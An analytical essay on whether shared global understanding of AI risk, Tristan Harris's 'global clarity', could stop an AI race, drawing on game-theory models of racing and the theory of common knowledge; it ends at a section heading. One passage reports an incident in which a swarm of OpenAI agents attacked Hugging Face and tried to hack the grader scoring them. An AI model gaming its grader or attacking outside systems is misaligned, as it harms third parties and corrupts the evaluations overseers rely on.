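# Can a shared global understanding of AI risk steer how AI is deployed?

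## The claim that "global clarity" would change the course of AI

A handful of companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and Elon Musk's xAI, build the most capable general-purpose AI systems. People who work on AI policy call them frontier developers. Several of their leaders have publicly warned that the technology could do enormous harm, but they keep building it, often arguing that a less careful rival would otherwise get there first. Tristan Harris thinks "global clarity" could break this pattern. He uses the term for a worldwide understanding that the present course of AI is unacceptable, which everyone knows everyone else shares. Harris is an American technologist who was once a design ethicist at Google and is now president of the Center for Humane Technology, an organisation best known for criticising social media. He proposed the idea in a talk at the TED conference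 in Vancouver on 9 April 2025.

### Harris's argument

The talk begins with social media. In *The Narrow Path*, the text he published afterwards, Harris (2025) recalls warning that a business model built on holding people's attention would reward addiction and division. People first doubted the harm and then called it inevitable, but he thinks it resulted from design choices that the companies could have made differently. He sees the same thing happening faster with AI. Companies and countries are racing towards artificial general intelligence (AGI), a system that could do most of the intellectual work people do, and the race rewards shortcuts on safety. Harris asks why the race continues if everyone finds it insane, and answers that many people believe it is inevitable. He distinguishes this from believing that stopping is difficult, because someone who thinks stopping is difficult still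 looks for a way to do it.

Harris (2025) explains the mechanism most clearly in the transcript of his talk, *Why AI Is Our Ultimate Test and Greatest Invitation*. He imagines a world confused about AI, in which each builder knows that the world is confused, thinks someone else will build the system if he does not, and knows that the other builders think so too. Racing is then the rational choice for each of them. The builders share an expectation and make it true by acting on it. Global clarity would replace that expectation with a different one. In the published version, if "everyone knows that everyone knows that the path is insane", coordinating becomes rational even before anyone knows what the better path is. On stage, Harris described only what follows if everyone *believes* the path is insane. This is a weaker condition, because everyone can hold that belief while thinking that no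 one else does.

Harris supports all this with nuclear testing, the ozone layer and the editing of human embryos, where he thinks clarity about a danger led to restraint. For the argument to work with AI, four things have to hold:

1. The people whose decisions matter believe that the risk is serious.
2. They know that the others believe it too.
3. That knowledge changes what each of them stands to gain by racing.
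4. They then agree on something definite and keep to it.

Harris spends most of the talk on the danger itself. He mostly asserts, with the word "rational", that knowing about the danger would change what anyone stands to gain. Whether it would depends on the kind of contest the builders are in. If each would prefer to hold back as long as the others did, assurance about the others may be enough. But if each does better by racing whatever the others do, they can know one another's fears and still race. The first steps he proposed in Vancouver were product liability, protection for whistleblowers and limits on AI companions for children, all of which a single country could pass into law without an international agreement. By March 2026, on Nate Hagens's podcast The Great Simplification, he was asking for a treaty or some other global agreement on AI that people could lose control of, and he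 conceded that national laws alone would not end the competition.

### Knowing, and knowing that others know

An engineer finds that the boiler in a building of twelve households leaks carbon monoxide. If she tells only one tenant, that tenant has private knowledge. If she puts a sealed copy of her report through every door and everyone reads it, the households have mutual knowledge. They all know about the leak, but none can tell whether the others received or read the report. If she reads the report aloud at a meeting of all twelve households, the leak becomes common knowledge. Everyone knows about it, everyone knows that everyone knows, and so on without end, because they all saw each other listening.

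Suppose a new boiler needs money from at least nine households, and nobody wants to pay into a fund that never fills. A tenant who is willing to pay may still hold back after the letters, but she has less reason to after the meeting, because it has changed her second-order belief, which is her belief about what other people believe. Such beliefs can be badly wrong. If ten of the twelve tenants want the new boiler, but each supposes that most of the others would call it a waste of money, they are in a state of pluralistic ignorance, in which most people hold a view and wrongly think that most others do not. A show of hands would help a great deal in that case. It would not change the choice of a tenant who hopes the other eleven will pay for her heating, because she would rather keep her money even when she knows what they know and knows that they know it.

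The boiler is also an easier case than AI because a meter can show whether it leaks. "The path is insane" is a judgment, and two people with the same facts may disagree about it. Harris assumes they would agree. He told his audience that someone building AI in China, France or the Middle East would feel as they did if shown what they had just seen. His evidence was a show of hands, in which nearly everyone in the hall indicated that they were uncomfortable. A show of hands is a very good way to make an opinion common knowledge, since everyone can see how everyone else responds. But this one is very weak evidence about engineers in China, because it came from people who go to TED conferences and had just heard one side of the case.

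Harris's favourite illustration is *The Day After*, an American television drama about nuclear war that drew a vast audience in the United States in the early 1980s and was later shown on Soviet television. On The Great Simplification, he argued that each side then knew the other had seen the same horror and did not want it, and he credited the film with contributing to the meeting of Reagan and Gorbachev at Reykjavik. However, the two leaders met in October 1986, and Harris himself puts the Soviet broadcast in 1989. The film may well have moved Reagan, but the two publics could not yet have had the common knowledge that Harris describes.

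### Which decisions, and which risks

Harris describes society as "rolling out" AI, a phrase that covers several decisions. Training a system means running a learning process over very large amounts of data until the model has its abilities. Deploying it means putting it to use, inside or outside the company that made it. A developer decides whether to release a model to the public; whether its own staff may use it, for instance to write the code of its successor; what tools the model may operate, such as a web browser or the company's servers; and how quickly each step follows the last. A shared view of the risk might change one of these decisions without changing the others.

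Even people who now want a slower pace disagree about what should slow. According to Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan*, Musk thought that research was unlikely to slow but that companies could withhold new capabilities from public deployment. Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, wants more than that. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) writes that pacing "does not mean halting model training or technical progress", but that companies should take enough time to make their models safe and outside evaluators should confirm it. Withholding models from the public would not have dealt with either of the two dangers that changed his mind. One is AI's growing role in building the next generation of AI, an internal use that Musk's version would leave alone. The other was an incident in which a swarm of OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging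 Face, a company whose site developers use to share AI models, and tried to hack the "grader" that was scoring their work.

People also often mean different things by "AI risk". Misuse means someone uses a system to do harm, such as breaking into computers or making a biological weapon. Loss of control means a system pursues ends its operators did not intend and they can no longer stop it. Concentration of power means the company or state that owns the strongest systems escapes the checks that bind everyone else. Job loss means AI takes over paid work faster than people can find other work. Harris lists all four, while Amodei's summary of the risks names loss of control, misuse and economic disruption. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (2026), Dave Karpf, a longtime critic of technology executives' manifestos, asks whether the industry should police itself at all and wants the public to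 stop entrusting Amodei with so much power.

These fears call for conflicting remedies, for reasons Harris gives in his own talk. He describes two axes. Along one, which he calls "let it rip", everyone gets powerful AI and the likely result is chaos. Along the other, "lock it down", a few trusted players keep it and the likely result is dystopia. Fear of bioterrorism is a reason to want the technology in few hands, while fear of unaccountable companies is a reason to want it in many. People with either fear could agree that the present path is unacceptable, because that statement leaves open which other path to take.

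Some informed people would not agree even to that much. In the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor compare AI to transformative technologies such as electricity and the internet, and reject the view of it as akin to a separate, potentially superintelligent species. The newsletter writer Zvi Mowshowitz, in *The Pacing of the Frontier*, attributes most sincere disagreement about AI policy to different expectations of how fast the systems will improve and what they will be able to do. He also cites disputes over how dangerous a given capability would be and which forms of coordination exist. In Mounk's interview *Dan Williams on Why AI (Probably) Won't Kill Us*, the philosopher Dan Williams blames the subject's uncertainty for "spectacular levels of disagreement even about relatively basic things". Publicizing people's views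 will not by itself resolve such disagreement, because people who sincerely expect different futures are not in pluralistic ignorance, and learning one another's views would show them how far apart they are.

### Whether knowledge is the missing part

Perhaps the whole world need not agree. In April 2026, Katja Grace of the research group AI Impacts asked in *An easy coordination problem?* (Grace, 2026) why coordination should be difficult in practice. She pointed out that Amodei, Musk, Sam Altman of OpenAI and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind, four of the people apparently caught in an arms race, themselves say that AI is a huge and imminent danger. She asks whether a pause would really fail to happen if these four decided together that they wanted one, and whether they could not persuade the other people they needed and work out how to check on one another. Those other people include the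 leader of China, and Grace asks whether none of the four has his phone number or anything he wants. One of the four is a world team champion at Diplomacy, a board game of negotiation and betrayal, and Grace does not feel that they are making their best effort.

*An easy coordination problem* is short and consists largely of questions, so it asks doubters to disprove its claim without proving the claim itself. Readers of a forum copy replied with objections. One suggested that Altman, Amodei and Hassabis may keep their power only as long as their companies make progress in AI. Another doubted that chief executives control their companies as fully as they like people to think. A third gave an example in which two companies could settle for half of the world's resources each, or they could race, each with a 49 per cent chance of taking everything and with a 2 per cent chance of destroying the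 world. Settling is slightly better on average, since it gives each company 50 per cent of the resources and racing gives it 49. But a leader will race if he values all the resources at a little more than twice as much as half of them and considers the end of the world no worse than losing. He can do so even if he fully understands the danger and knows what his rival thinks about it.

Events soon partly tested Grace's question. In July, more than 1,200 employees of leading AI companies, including Amodei and OpenAI's chief scientist Jakub Pachocki, signed a statement asking the American government to help build the means to slow AI down if necessary (Fortune, 2026). In September, after Amodei's essay, Altman, Musk and Hassabis all supported his proposal, according to Alberto's *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*. All four of Grace's leaders had now taken the same side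 publicly, so each could know where the others stood. President Trump rejected the plan, and China's *Global Times* called it an attempt to curb Chinese AI. In November, Amodei (2026) wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that stopping or pausing AI development was "both infeasible and undesirable". He argued that authoritarian states must not get there first and that the benefits are great, and he believes that careful companies can build AI safely. Grace had asked what would happen if the four decided that they wanted to pause. At least one of them does not want to, so her question about feasibility remains unanswered. Nor can we infer from a leader's warnings of grave danger that he would stop if he were sure the others would too.

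This fits Karpf's view that new technology bends towards money, and that regulation changes its course by rewarding some uses and punishing others. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) reported that AI builders increasingly agree a slowdown may soon be necessary, but that no single company can risk slowing down alone. If that is right, the first two of Harris's conditions already hold to a fair degree among industry leaders, and the obstacle is what each would lose by acting on what they all know.

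Knowledge of the danger has even led people to start rival AI projects. Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* alarmed Musk in 2014, and Goertzel (2026) recalls in *The Depth-Psychology of Dario's Precalculatedly Abortive "AI Slowdown"* that Musk responded by trying to build AGI himself. Harris tells much the same history on The Great Simplification. In his account, OpenAI began because Musk came away from a meeting with Larry Page of Google convinced that Page did not care whether humans survived, and Amodei later left to start Anthropic because he thought OpenAI was not careful enough. Harris had written that "clarity generates agency", and these founders had both. He could fairly answer that they knew the danger but had no assurance that others would stop, because each distrusted a particular rival and expected the others to carry on. But a better understanding of the danger would not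 have given them a reason to trust one another.

A more modest case for common knowledge survives this. The forum post *AI company heads should sign the Superintelligence Statement (by their professed values)* urges employees to press their leaders to sign a public call against building superintelligent AI. That would make it harder for the leaders to say that coordination will never happen, which the post calls "an awfully convenient belief". Signing would remove one excuse without changing the rewards for racing. Karpf and Harris agree that those rewards need to change and that nothing about the future of AI is inevitable. They disagree about what has to come first, and Karpf would start with the rewards. Yet rules that change the rewards need politicians' votes, and politicians vote partly on what they think the public believes, so Karpf's approach also depends on second-order belief.

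## When a shared view of risk changes the incentive to race

Suppose the leaders of two countries agree that a careless race to AGI could end in catastrophe, and each knows that the other agrees. They may still race, because only one of them can win and the shared danger may not outweigh the prize. Game theory, the mathematics of choices whose results depend on what others choose, can show when it does. Abraham, Kavner and Moon (2025) applied it to this question in *A Prisoner’s Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*, written at RAND, an American public policy research organisation. They expect countries to have reason to accelerate until they find ways of coordinating "grounded in a common knowledge of the global risks", which is close to what Harris claims. But their model also shows how serious a shared danger has to be before common knowledge of it makes a difference.

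### Weighing the prize against the danger

In the model, two countries each choose between a baseline pace and an accelerated one, which puts less effort into reducing risk. Each chooses once, without seeing the other's choice. One of them is certain to develop AGI. The winner receives a payoff A, and the other receives a smaller payoff B from adopting what the winner built. If both move at the same pace, they have an even chance of winning. If only one accelerates, the other's chance falls to x, which is less than one half. If either accelerates, both payoffs fall by c, which stands for the harm that could come from misuse, loss of control or a war between great powers.

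Accelerating against a cautious rival raises a country's chance of winning from 0.5 to 1 − x. Accelerating against a rival that is also accelerating raises it from x to 0.5. The increase is 0.5 − x in both cases, and winning is worth A − B more than losing, so accelerating always brings an expected gain of

G = (0.5 − x)(A − B)

A country that accelerates while its rival holds back brings the loss c on both of them. If the rival is already accelerating, both will suffer c anyway, so the country loses nothing more by accelerating too.

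When G is greater than c, the countries are in a prisoner's dilemma. Each does better by accelerating, no matter what the other does, though both would be better off if both held back. When c is greater than G, they are in a coordination game, in which each does best by doing what it expects the other to do. The outcome is then stable if both hold back or if both accelerate, because neither country gains by changing its choice alone.

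To illustrate the difference, suppose A is 100, B is 20 and x is 0.3, so that G is 0.2 × 80, or 16. These numbers are not RAND's. The table shows what one country can expect to receive at two levels of danger.

| Shared cost | This country's choice | Rival holds back | Rival accelerates |
|---|---|---|---|
| c = 10 | Hold back | 60 | 34 |
| c = 10 | Accelerate | 66 | 50 |
| c = 25 | Hold back | 60 | 19 |
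| c = 25 | Accelerate | 51 | 35 |

When c is 10, each country does better by accelerating, whatever its rival does. Both therefore accelerate and get 50 each, though each would have got 60 if both had held back. When c is 25, each country does better by doing what it expects its rival to do. If the rival holds back, holding back gets it 60 rather than 51, and if the rival accelerates, accelerating gets it 35 rather than 19.

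A country that is unsure whether its rival will hold back has to consider how likely that is. Call this probability q. Accelerating gains G for certain but adds the cost c only if the rival would have held back, so the expected extra cost is q × c. Holding back is the better choice when q × c is greater than G, which means q must be greater than G/c. This threshold is called the required confidence. In the example it is 16/25, so a country should hold back only if it thinks its rival is more than 64 per cent likely to do so.

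A shared view of the danger therefore makes restraint possible only if it puts c above 16. If both governments used to think that c was 5 and now think it is 15, they are far more frightened than before, but both will still accelerate. At 17 restraint becomes possible, but each would have to be 94 per cent sure that the other would hold back. The required confidence falls to 50 per cent when c is 32 and to 10 per cent when it is 160. It never reaches zero, because in this model one reckless country is enough to bring the whole cost on everyone, and a country gains nothing by holding back alone. Harris wrote that coordinating becomes rational once everyone knows that everyone knows the path is insane. In RAND's model this is true only if "insane" means that the danger is greater than the gain from racing, and only for a country that expects the other to hold back too.

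### Two countries that see different dangers

Suppose one country believes c is 25, the other believes it is 10, and each knows what the other believes. The less worried country will accelerate whatever the other does. The more worried country knows this, so it accelerates too, because it expects 35 from accelerating and only 19 from holding back. By its own estimate it could have had 60, but nothing more it learns about the danger will help, because the obstacle is what the other government believes.

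The same thing can happen when both countries believe that c is 25 but each wrongly thinks the other believes it is 10. This is pluralistic ignorance between two governments, and the case that best suits Harris's argument. If they could reveal their true beliefs convincingly, each would have a reason to expect restraint, and both could move from 35 to 60. But if each thought there was only a 60 per cent chance that the other was equally worried, both would still accelerate, since each needs 64 per cent to hold back. And if both believe that c is 10, revealing that would only confirm that each was right to expect the other to race.

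RAND's model leaves all this out because it assumes that the two countries have the same information and draw the same conclusions from it. Abraham and colleagues list incomplete information and differing perceptions among the limits of their work, and note that countries may look at the same information and see different risks. This is the most important limit for Harris's argument, because the model already assumes the agreement he hopes to bring about.

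Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, point out that one cannot count AI the way one counts planes or missiles, and that assessments of what it can do are imprecise and often wrong. They therefore expect countries to disagree about how AI affects the balance of power. Two governments could agree about how likely a catastrophe is and still disagree about G, because each has its own estimate of who is ahead and what winning would bring.

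The model also has only two players, and it assumes that governments decide how fast their companies go. Harris wants companies to coordinate too. With more players, the required confidence is harder to reach. Suppose there are five developers, any one of which can impose the whole cost on the others, and a developer still gains 16 by accelerating. A developer that fears a cost of 25 then needs to be 64 per cent sure that all four rivals will hold back before it holds back too. If the rivals decide independently, each must be about 89 per cent likely to hold back.

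Abraham and colleagues name several other assumptions that could change the result. A country that comes second might benefit from the winner's efforts, which would make racing less attractive. Small accidents might cause a public backlash that slows whoever accelerated. One country might value winning more than the other, or be better able to push the risks onto others. If a second accelerating country added to the danger, then holding back would reduce the danger even when the rival accelerated.

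### Returns along the way

A race that lasts for years involves more than a single choice, so Abraham and colleagues also model it as a series of rounds. In each round, there is a probability p that AGI does not arrive. If it does arrive, the game ends with the payoffs described above. Otherwise, each country collects a return on its progress so far, and the race continues. These interim returns bring deployment into the model, because a country earns them by using each new system before anyone has AGI.

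In the simplest version, each country picks a pace and keeps to it until the end. Let C be what a country earns per round when both hold back, and let F be what it earns if it accelerates alone. Mutual restraint is stable when

((1 − p)/p)(G − c) < C − F

Suppose p is 0.9, meaning a 90 per cent chance in each round that AGI does not arrive. The first fraction is then one ninth. With G at 16 and c at 25, the left-hand side is −1, so restraint fails once accelerating earns more than 1 extra unit per round. This is because nine rounds pass on average before AGI arrives, so one extra unit per round adds up to 9, the amount by which the danger exceeds the gain from racing (25 − 16).

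This incentive is small compared with a prize of 100, but it can work even if nobody changes their mind about the danger. Two countries could agree that AGI built in haste would be a disaster and still rush for what each new model earns in the meantime. Interim returns can also favor restraint. When c is only 10, restraint would require the cautious country to earn two thirds of a unit more per round than the accelerating one, which might happen if customers paid more for systems they trusted.

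Restraint is easier to sustain when countries can respond to each other. Abraham and colleagues examine a "grim trigger", a strategy in which both countries hold back until one of them accelerates, after which both accelerate for good. A country that breaks the agreement gets ahead for only one round. With p at 0.9, there is a one-in-ten chance that AGI arrives in that round, so the expected advantage is a tenth of 16, or 1.6. But the country also makes it certain that someone will eventually develop AGI at the accelerated pace, with a harm of c to everyone. If interim returns are the same whatever the countries do, the threat keeps both cautious whenever c is above 1.6. Even the danger of 10, which was far too small to restrain them when they chose only once, would then be enough.

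So a moderate shared fear can support restraint, but only if each country expects to be caught if it breaks the agreement. Abraham and colleagues stress that countries need ways of detecting whether their rivals are cooperating. The length of a round is in effect the time it takes to notice a breach and respond. At a danger of 10, the agreement collapses if AGI is more than 62.5 per cent likely to arrive before that response. It also collapses if both countries would gain about one unit more per round by accelerating together than by holding back together. And if both countries in a prisoner's dilemma knew which round would be the last, neither would have anything to fear in that round, so both would accelerate. Neither would then have a reason to hold back in the round before it, and so on back to the first.

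### How bad losing control would have to be

The RAND model leaves open whether the real race is a prisoner's dilemma or a coordination game. *The Manhattan Trap* (Katzke and Futerman, 2024) argues that it is a coordination game, accepting for the sake of argument the assumptions of people who want to race. Those people think the first state to build superintelligence, an AI far better than people at almost everything, will gain a decisive military advantage. They also think that states are rational, put their own survival first and understand what superintelligence would mean.

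They find that a state would have to get past three dangers to benefit from winning the race. Its rivals would see its project as a threat to their survival and might attack before it was finished. If the state finished, it might lose control of a system that is by assumption stronger than any army. If it kept control, the few people in charge of the system would have the same decisive advantage over their own country, and could end the democracy the project was meant to defend. Given these dangers, they argue, each state would prefer that nobody raced, and would race only if it expected the other to. They call this a trust dilemma, which has the same structure as RAND's coordination game.

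In their illustration, a state gets 10 if both hold back, 2 if it races alone, 1 if both race and 0 if it holds back alone. (The printed table matches their argument only if one reads the second player's payoff first.) With these payoffs, holding back is the better choice if the state is more than one ninth, or about 11 per cent, confident that its rival will do the same, far below the 64 per cent in the earlier example. Katzke and Futerman also argue in general terms that the better mutual restraint is than mutual racing, the less confident a state has to be that its rival will hold back. But the payoffs are only illustrative, so they show what follows if racing is this bad and are not evidence that it is.

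In another of their examples, the United States could build superintelligence with a 10 per cent risk of a loss of control that threatens human survival. If it does not, there is a 20 per cent chance that China will. The American government understands the danger but considers Chinese dominance exactly as bad as a loss of control, so it races, preferring a 10 per cent chance of the worst outcome to a 20 per cent chance. It would hold back only if it were at least 90 per cent sure that China would not build it.

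In *Against racing to AGI*, Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025) start from a prisoner's dilemma and revise its payoffs. Mutual restraint initially gives each side 3, winning unopposed gives 4, mutual racing gives each side 2, and holding back alone gives 0. They argue that racing brings several separate risks of catastrophe, including preventive war and the misuse of AI that works as intended, so they lower the value of mutual racing from 2 to 1. They also doubt that a winner could dominate everyone else, because it would need a large lead, and rivals could steal its models or sabotage its data centres before it gained that lead. They therefore lower the value of winning unopposed from 4 to 3, the same as for mutual restraint, and conclude that racing is no longer the dominant strategy.

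That conclusion is weaker than it sounds. In the revised table, racing is exactly as good as restraint if the other side holds back, and better if the other side races, so any doubt about the rival's restraint makes racing the better choice. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum warn against reading much into the numbers beyond their order, but this problem depends only on the order. The rest of the case has to come from their other arguments. One is that cooperation would bring further benefits, such as shared safety research. If these raised the value of mutual restraint from 3 to 4, a country would need to be only 50 per cent confident that its rival would hold back, instead of 100 per cent.

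Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum also argue that a country can influence what its rival does. If it races, it signals to the rival that restraint is hopeless, and so it may start the race it was afraid of losing. This matters because, in the RAND model, a country can only guess what its rival will do. They take no position on what a country should do if its rival is certain to race, because they consider that case unrealistic.

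In *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026) calculate how bad a loss of control would have to be to change the incentive to race. In their model, two states each choose whether to pause work on superintelligence or race. A safe win is worth 1, and in the harshest version of the contest a safe loss is worth 0. A state that wins after racing has a 15 per cent chance of losing control, while one that wins after pausing has no such risk. Loss of control harms everyone by some multiple of the value of a safe win. The model also accounts for how far ahead one state is and how uncertain the outcome is.

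For two evenly matched states in a winner-takes-all contest with little uncertainty, Roussel and colleagues' formulas give two thresholds. If losing control is less than about 1.6 times as bad as a safe win is good, both states race. Between 1.6 and 8.9 times, they are in a coordination game. Above 8.9 times, each pauses even if the other races. This last outcome is impossible in the RAND model, where if either country accelerates, both suffer the full harm, whoever wins. In Roussel and colleagues' model, the risk depends only on the winner's caution, so a state that pauses alone still has some chance of winning safely and preventing the catastrophe.

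A smaller prize makes restraint easier. If the loser keeps 30 per cent of the value of winning, the threshold for stable mutual restraint falls from 1.6 times to about 0.8. The threshold is also sensitive to the risk of racing, which Roussel and colleagues base on surveys of researchers. If that risk were 5 per cent, their formula would put the threshold at about 2.9 times, even though a state that cut fewer corners would also gain less speed.

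None of these thresholds is very high if "losing control" means human extinction, which most people would consider many times worse than a rival's victory. But the leader in Katzke and Futerman's example thinks a catastrophe is no worse than a defeat, so in Roussel and colleagues' terms his multiple is zero. Whether a shared understanding of AI risk changes anything may therefore depend less on how likely leaders think a catastrophe is than on how much worse than defeat they think it would be. A report on the evidence can inform leaders about the likelihood, but it can't settle how much worse than defeat a catastrophe would be.

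Roussel and colleagues believe that governments and the public increasingly see a loss of control as damaging, and that a moratorium may be closer to states' self-interest than people assume, though they admit there currently seems to be limited room for one. Their evidence is mostly open letters, American opinion polls and the safety institutes that governments founded in 2023 and 2024. It shows that concern has grown, but not that any government's estimate has passed the threshold. Their paper is a preprint that has not been peer reviewed, and two of its seven authors are affiliated with the Future of Life Institute, which published the Statement on Superintelligence calling for a prohibition. Dung is also one of the seven, so this paper and *Against racing to AGI* are not wholly independent.

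The papers all treat a state as one person with one set of interests, a simplification that matters for Harris's argument. Roussel and colleagues point out that an American president also has to win an election within four years, and may therefore do things that are bad for the country over a longer period. When an outcome is worse for a country's citizens but better for its leaders, a shared understanding of the national interest will not be enough to change what those leaders do.

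### When information makes the race more dangerous

More knowledge can make an AI race more dangerous. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models several teams competing to build the first powerful AI. Each team decides how much care to take, and taking less care improves its chance of finishing first. More teams and more hostility between them can raise the risk of a disaster, especially if taking risks contributes more to success than skill does. Surprisingly, the risk also rises when the teams know more about each other.

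Adding uncertainty about who is ahead to Roussel and colleagues' model shows how better information could start a race. Suppose one of two countries has a lead that would give it an 88 per cent chance of winning if both went at the same pace, but neither knows which is ahead. A safe win is worth 1, a rival's safe win 0, and a loss of control −1.8. If both pause, each has an even chance of a safe win and so expects 0.50. A country that races while its rival pauses expects only 0.39, so a mutual pause is stable. Once a reliable comparison is published, the country that is behind expects 0.12 if it pauses and 0.22 if it races, so it races. The leader still prefers to pause, but the chance of a catastrophe rises from zero to nearly 6 per cent.

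The same comparison would have made the world safer if the two countries had already been racing out of mistrust. Before the comparison, the chance of a catastrophe would have been 15 per cent. On learning that it was well ahead, the leader could have paused even though its rival did not, which would have cut the risk to the same 6 per cent. These figures extend the formulas of Roussel and colleagues, who only conjecture that uncertainty about who is ahead makes a moratorium easier to sustain. But the figures show that information about capabilities can do harm or good, depending on what the countries were doing before they had it.

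Later work supports a mixed view. Abraham and colleagues cite *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races* (2024), by Nicholas Emery-Xu, Andrew Park and Robert Trager, as evidence that changing what the racers know can promote cooperation. Roussel and colleagues cite the same article to support two claims that also appear in their own model: competitors are most tempted to cut corners when they are closely matched, and a smaller advantage for the winner leaves more room for a stable pause.

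Armstrong and his colleagues studied information about rivals' abilities, whereas Harris is asking people to share their knowledge of a danger. It is difficult in practice, though possible in principle, for a government to reveal how worried it is without revealing how far its laboratories have got. The most persuasive evidence that AI is dangerous is a demonstration of something dangerous it can do, and rivals would also learn from that demonstration what is possible and roughly who has achieved it.

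Certainty may do harm in a similar way. Roussel and colleagues find that states are more inclined to race when they are confident that superintelligence is possible. Their model supports a slightly different conclusion, because one of its two states always wins. Its measure of uncertainty reflects how far luck can overcome a lead. When luck matters more, cutting corners improves a state's chances less. For evenly matched states, doubling this uncertainty lowers the threshold for a stable pause from about 1.6 times the value of a safe win to about 0.8. A state that doubted whether anyone could build superintelligence might well be less eager to race, but the model does not include that kind of doubt.

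A shared belief in the power of AI can also lead to war. Katzke and Futerman argue that a state which expects its rival to gain a decisive advantage has a strong reason to attack first, perhaps by sabotaging data centres. They add that a state could race without provoking such an attack if its rivals did not understand what superintelligence would mean. Shared understanding therefore makes a race more dangerous if one happens anyway. Dan Hendrycks and colleagues have proposed using this fear to restrain states, through a system of deterrence in which states threaten to disable any project that gets too close to superintelligence. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum object that this works only if the main states already share certain beliefs about the danger and about one another's readiness to act. A state that did not share those beliefs might continue its project until it was attacked.

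### Whether warnings attract entrants

A related worry is that warnings about AI also make it more attractive, since a technology that could overpower every army on Earth would be worth having. In Katzke and Futerman's account, a state would have no motive to race for superintelligence if it did not know that superintelligence could bring a decisive advantage. A warning might therefore create a new competitor, and in *Racing to the Precipice*, additional competitors can make a disaster more likely.

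In RAND's model, this could undo the effect of a warning. Suppose a vivid account of AI's power persuades two governments that c is 25 rather than 10. If nothing else changes, they leave the prisoner's dilemma. But if the account also persuades them that winning is worth 200 rather than 100, G rises from 16 to 36. Because G is then greater than c, they are back in the dilemma and still racing, though more frightened than before. With the other numbers unchanged, a warning stops working altogether once it raises the value of winning by 45 per cent. Even a 30 per cent rise would increase the required confidence from 64 per cent to 88 per cent. Abraham and colleagues treat the danger and the prize as independent, but they note that a greater reward may come with a greater risk.

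Musk and Amodei are the best documented cases of people whose fears about AI led them to start rival projects. Musk's case better fits the worry that teaching people about AI's risks also shows them how powerful it might become, which prompts them to build it. Amodei already knew how powerful AI might become, and he was reacting to one company's carelessness.

The evidence about governments is thinner. In June 2024 Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, published *Situational Awareness*, in which he argued that superintelligence would give whoever had it a military advantage comparable only with nuclear weapons. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum write that the essay has reportedly been influential in American policy circles. That November the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which reports to Congress, recommended a programme modelled on the Manhattan Project to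 acquire AGI. This sequence does not prove that the essay led to the recommendation, and Katzke and Futerman wrote a month later that such ideas had not yet had much effect on American military or industrial policy. Aschenbrenner was also arguing for a race, so his essay better illustrates how claims about power can attract governments than how a warning can.

Warnings can also fail to make winning the AI race look less valuable. Rendall and colleagues report that in September 2026, in the days when he was rejecting Amodei's call for a slower pace, Trump proclaimed that "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!" But the United States was already racing by then, so this is not a case of a warning bringing in a new competitor.

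Two replies to the worry that warning about superintelligence will attract competitors have some force. The first is that the worry comes too late. Silence might have kept competitors away when few people had thought about superintelligence, but the leading companies now describe it as their goal and politicians talk about winning the race to it. The second is that if the people worried about AI stay silent, governments will hear only from those promoting it, and a government that has heard only about AI's power is more dangerous than one that has also heard about the risks.

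The other reply is that a good warning should reduce the perceived value of winning as well as increase the perceived danger. Katzke and Futerman argue that the power that makes superintelligence attractive also makes winning difficult to survive. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum add that the rapid self-improvement that might give one country a decisive lead would also make it more likely to lose control of its AI, which would leave it with no advantage over anyone. A government that believed this would value finishing first less. If A fell from 100 to 60 while c was 25, G would be 8, and the required confidence would fall from 64 per cent to 32 per cent. A leader who is told that AI will give its owner control of the world, but may also kill everyone, can still bet on winning and surviving. It would be more useful to persuade leaders that the winner may gain nothing.

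## How knowledge becomes common, and how it fails to

In a coordination game, such as an AI race whose danger outweighs the gain from winning, each side has to guess what the other expects it to do. David Hume noticed in the eighteenth century that people can act together only if they know what to expect of one another. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Common Knowledge* (2001), David Lewis gave the first full philosophical analysis of the problem in his 1969 book *Convention*.

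### Lewis's conventions and Aumann's definition

Lewis built on a puzzle from the economist Thomas Schelling. A couple, Robert and Liz, lose each other in a department store and have not agreed where to meet. Any floor will do, but Robert should go to the second floor only if he expects Liz to go there, and she will go there only if she expects him to. He has to think about what she thinks he thinks, and so on. Lewis's answer was that people settle such problems by convention. Everyone follows the same rule, such as driving on the right, because everyone expects the others to follow it, even though a different rule might have worked just as well. Such a rule rests on common knowledge, but nobody has to think an endless series of thoughts. Something everyone can observe is enough, if it gives each person reason to believe that the others observe it too and draw the same conclusion.

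The department store example also shows a gap in Harris's claim that coordinating becomes rational before anyone knows what the better path is. Suppose Robert and Liz have common knowledge that they are separated and that both want to meet. They will still miss each other if he goes to the exit and she goes to the coffee bar. They need a focal point, Schelling's term for a place that stands out to both of them. Two governments that both reject the present path would likewise need a specific limit to converge on.

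The mathematician Robert Aumann formally defined common knowledge in 1976. His definition starts with a list of all the ways the world might be. Each person can rule out some of these possibilities but cannot tell certain others apart, and she knows a fact if it holds in every possibility she cannot rule out. To test whether the fact is common knowledge, we start with the actual state of the world. We add every possibility that anyone would confuse with it, then every possibility that anyone would confuse with one of those, and continue until there is nothing left to add. The fact is common knowledge if it holds in all of these possibilities. It must hold even in those that everyone knows are not the actual state of the world.

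Aumann used this definition to prove that if two rational people start from the same assumptions, and their estimates of some probability are common knowledge between them, the estimates must be equal, even if the two have seen different evidence. So when experts' estimates of AI risk are common knowledge but still differ, the experts either started from different assumptions or do not reason as Aumann's theorem requires.

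### Rubinstein's electronic mail game

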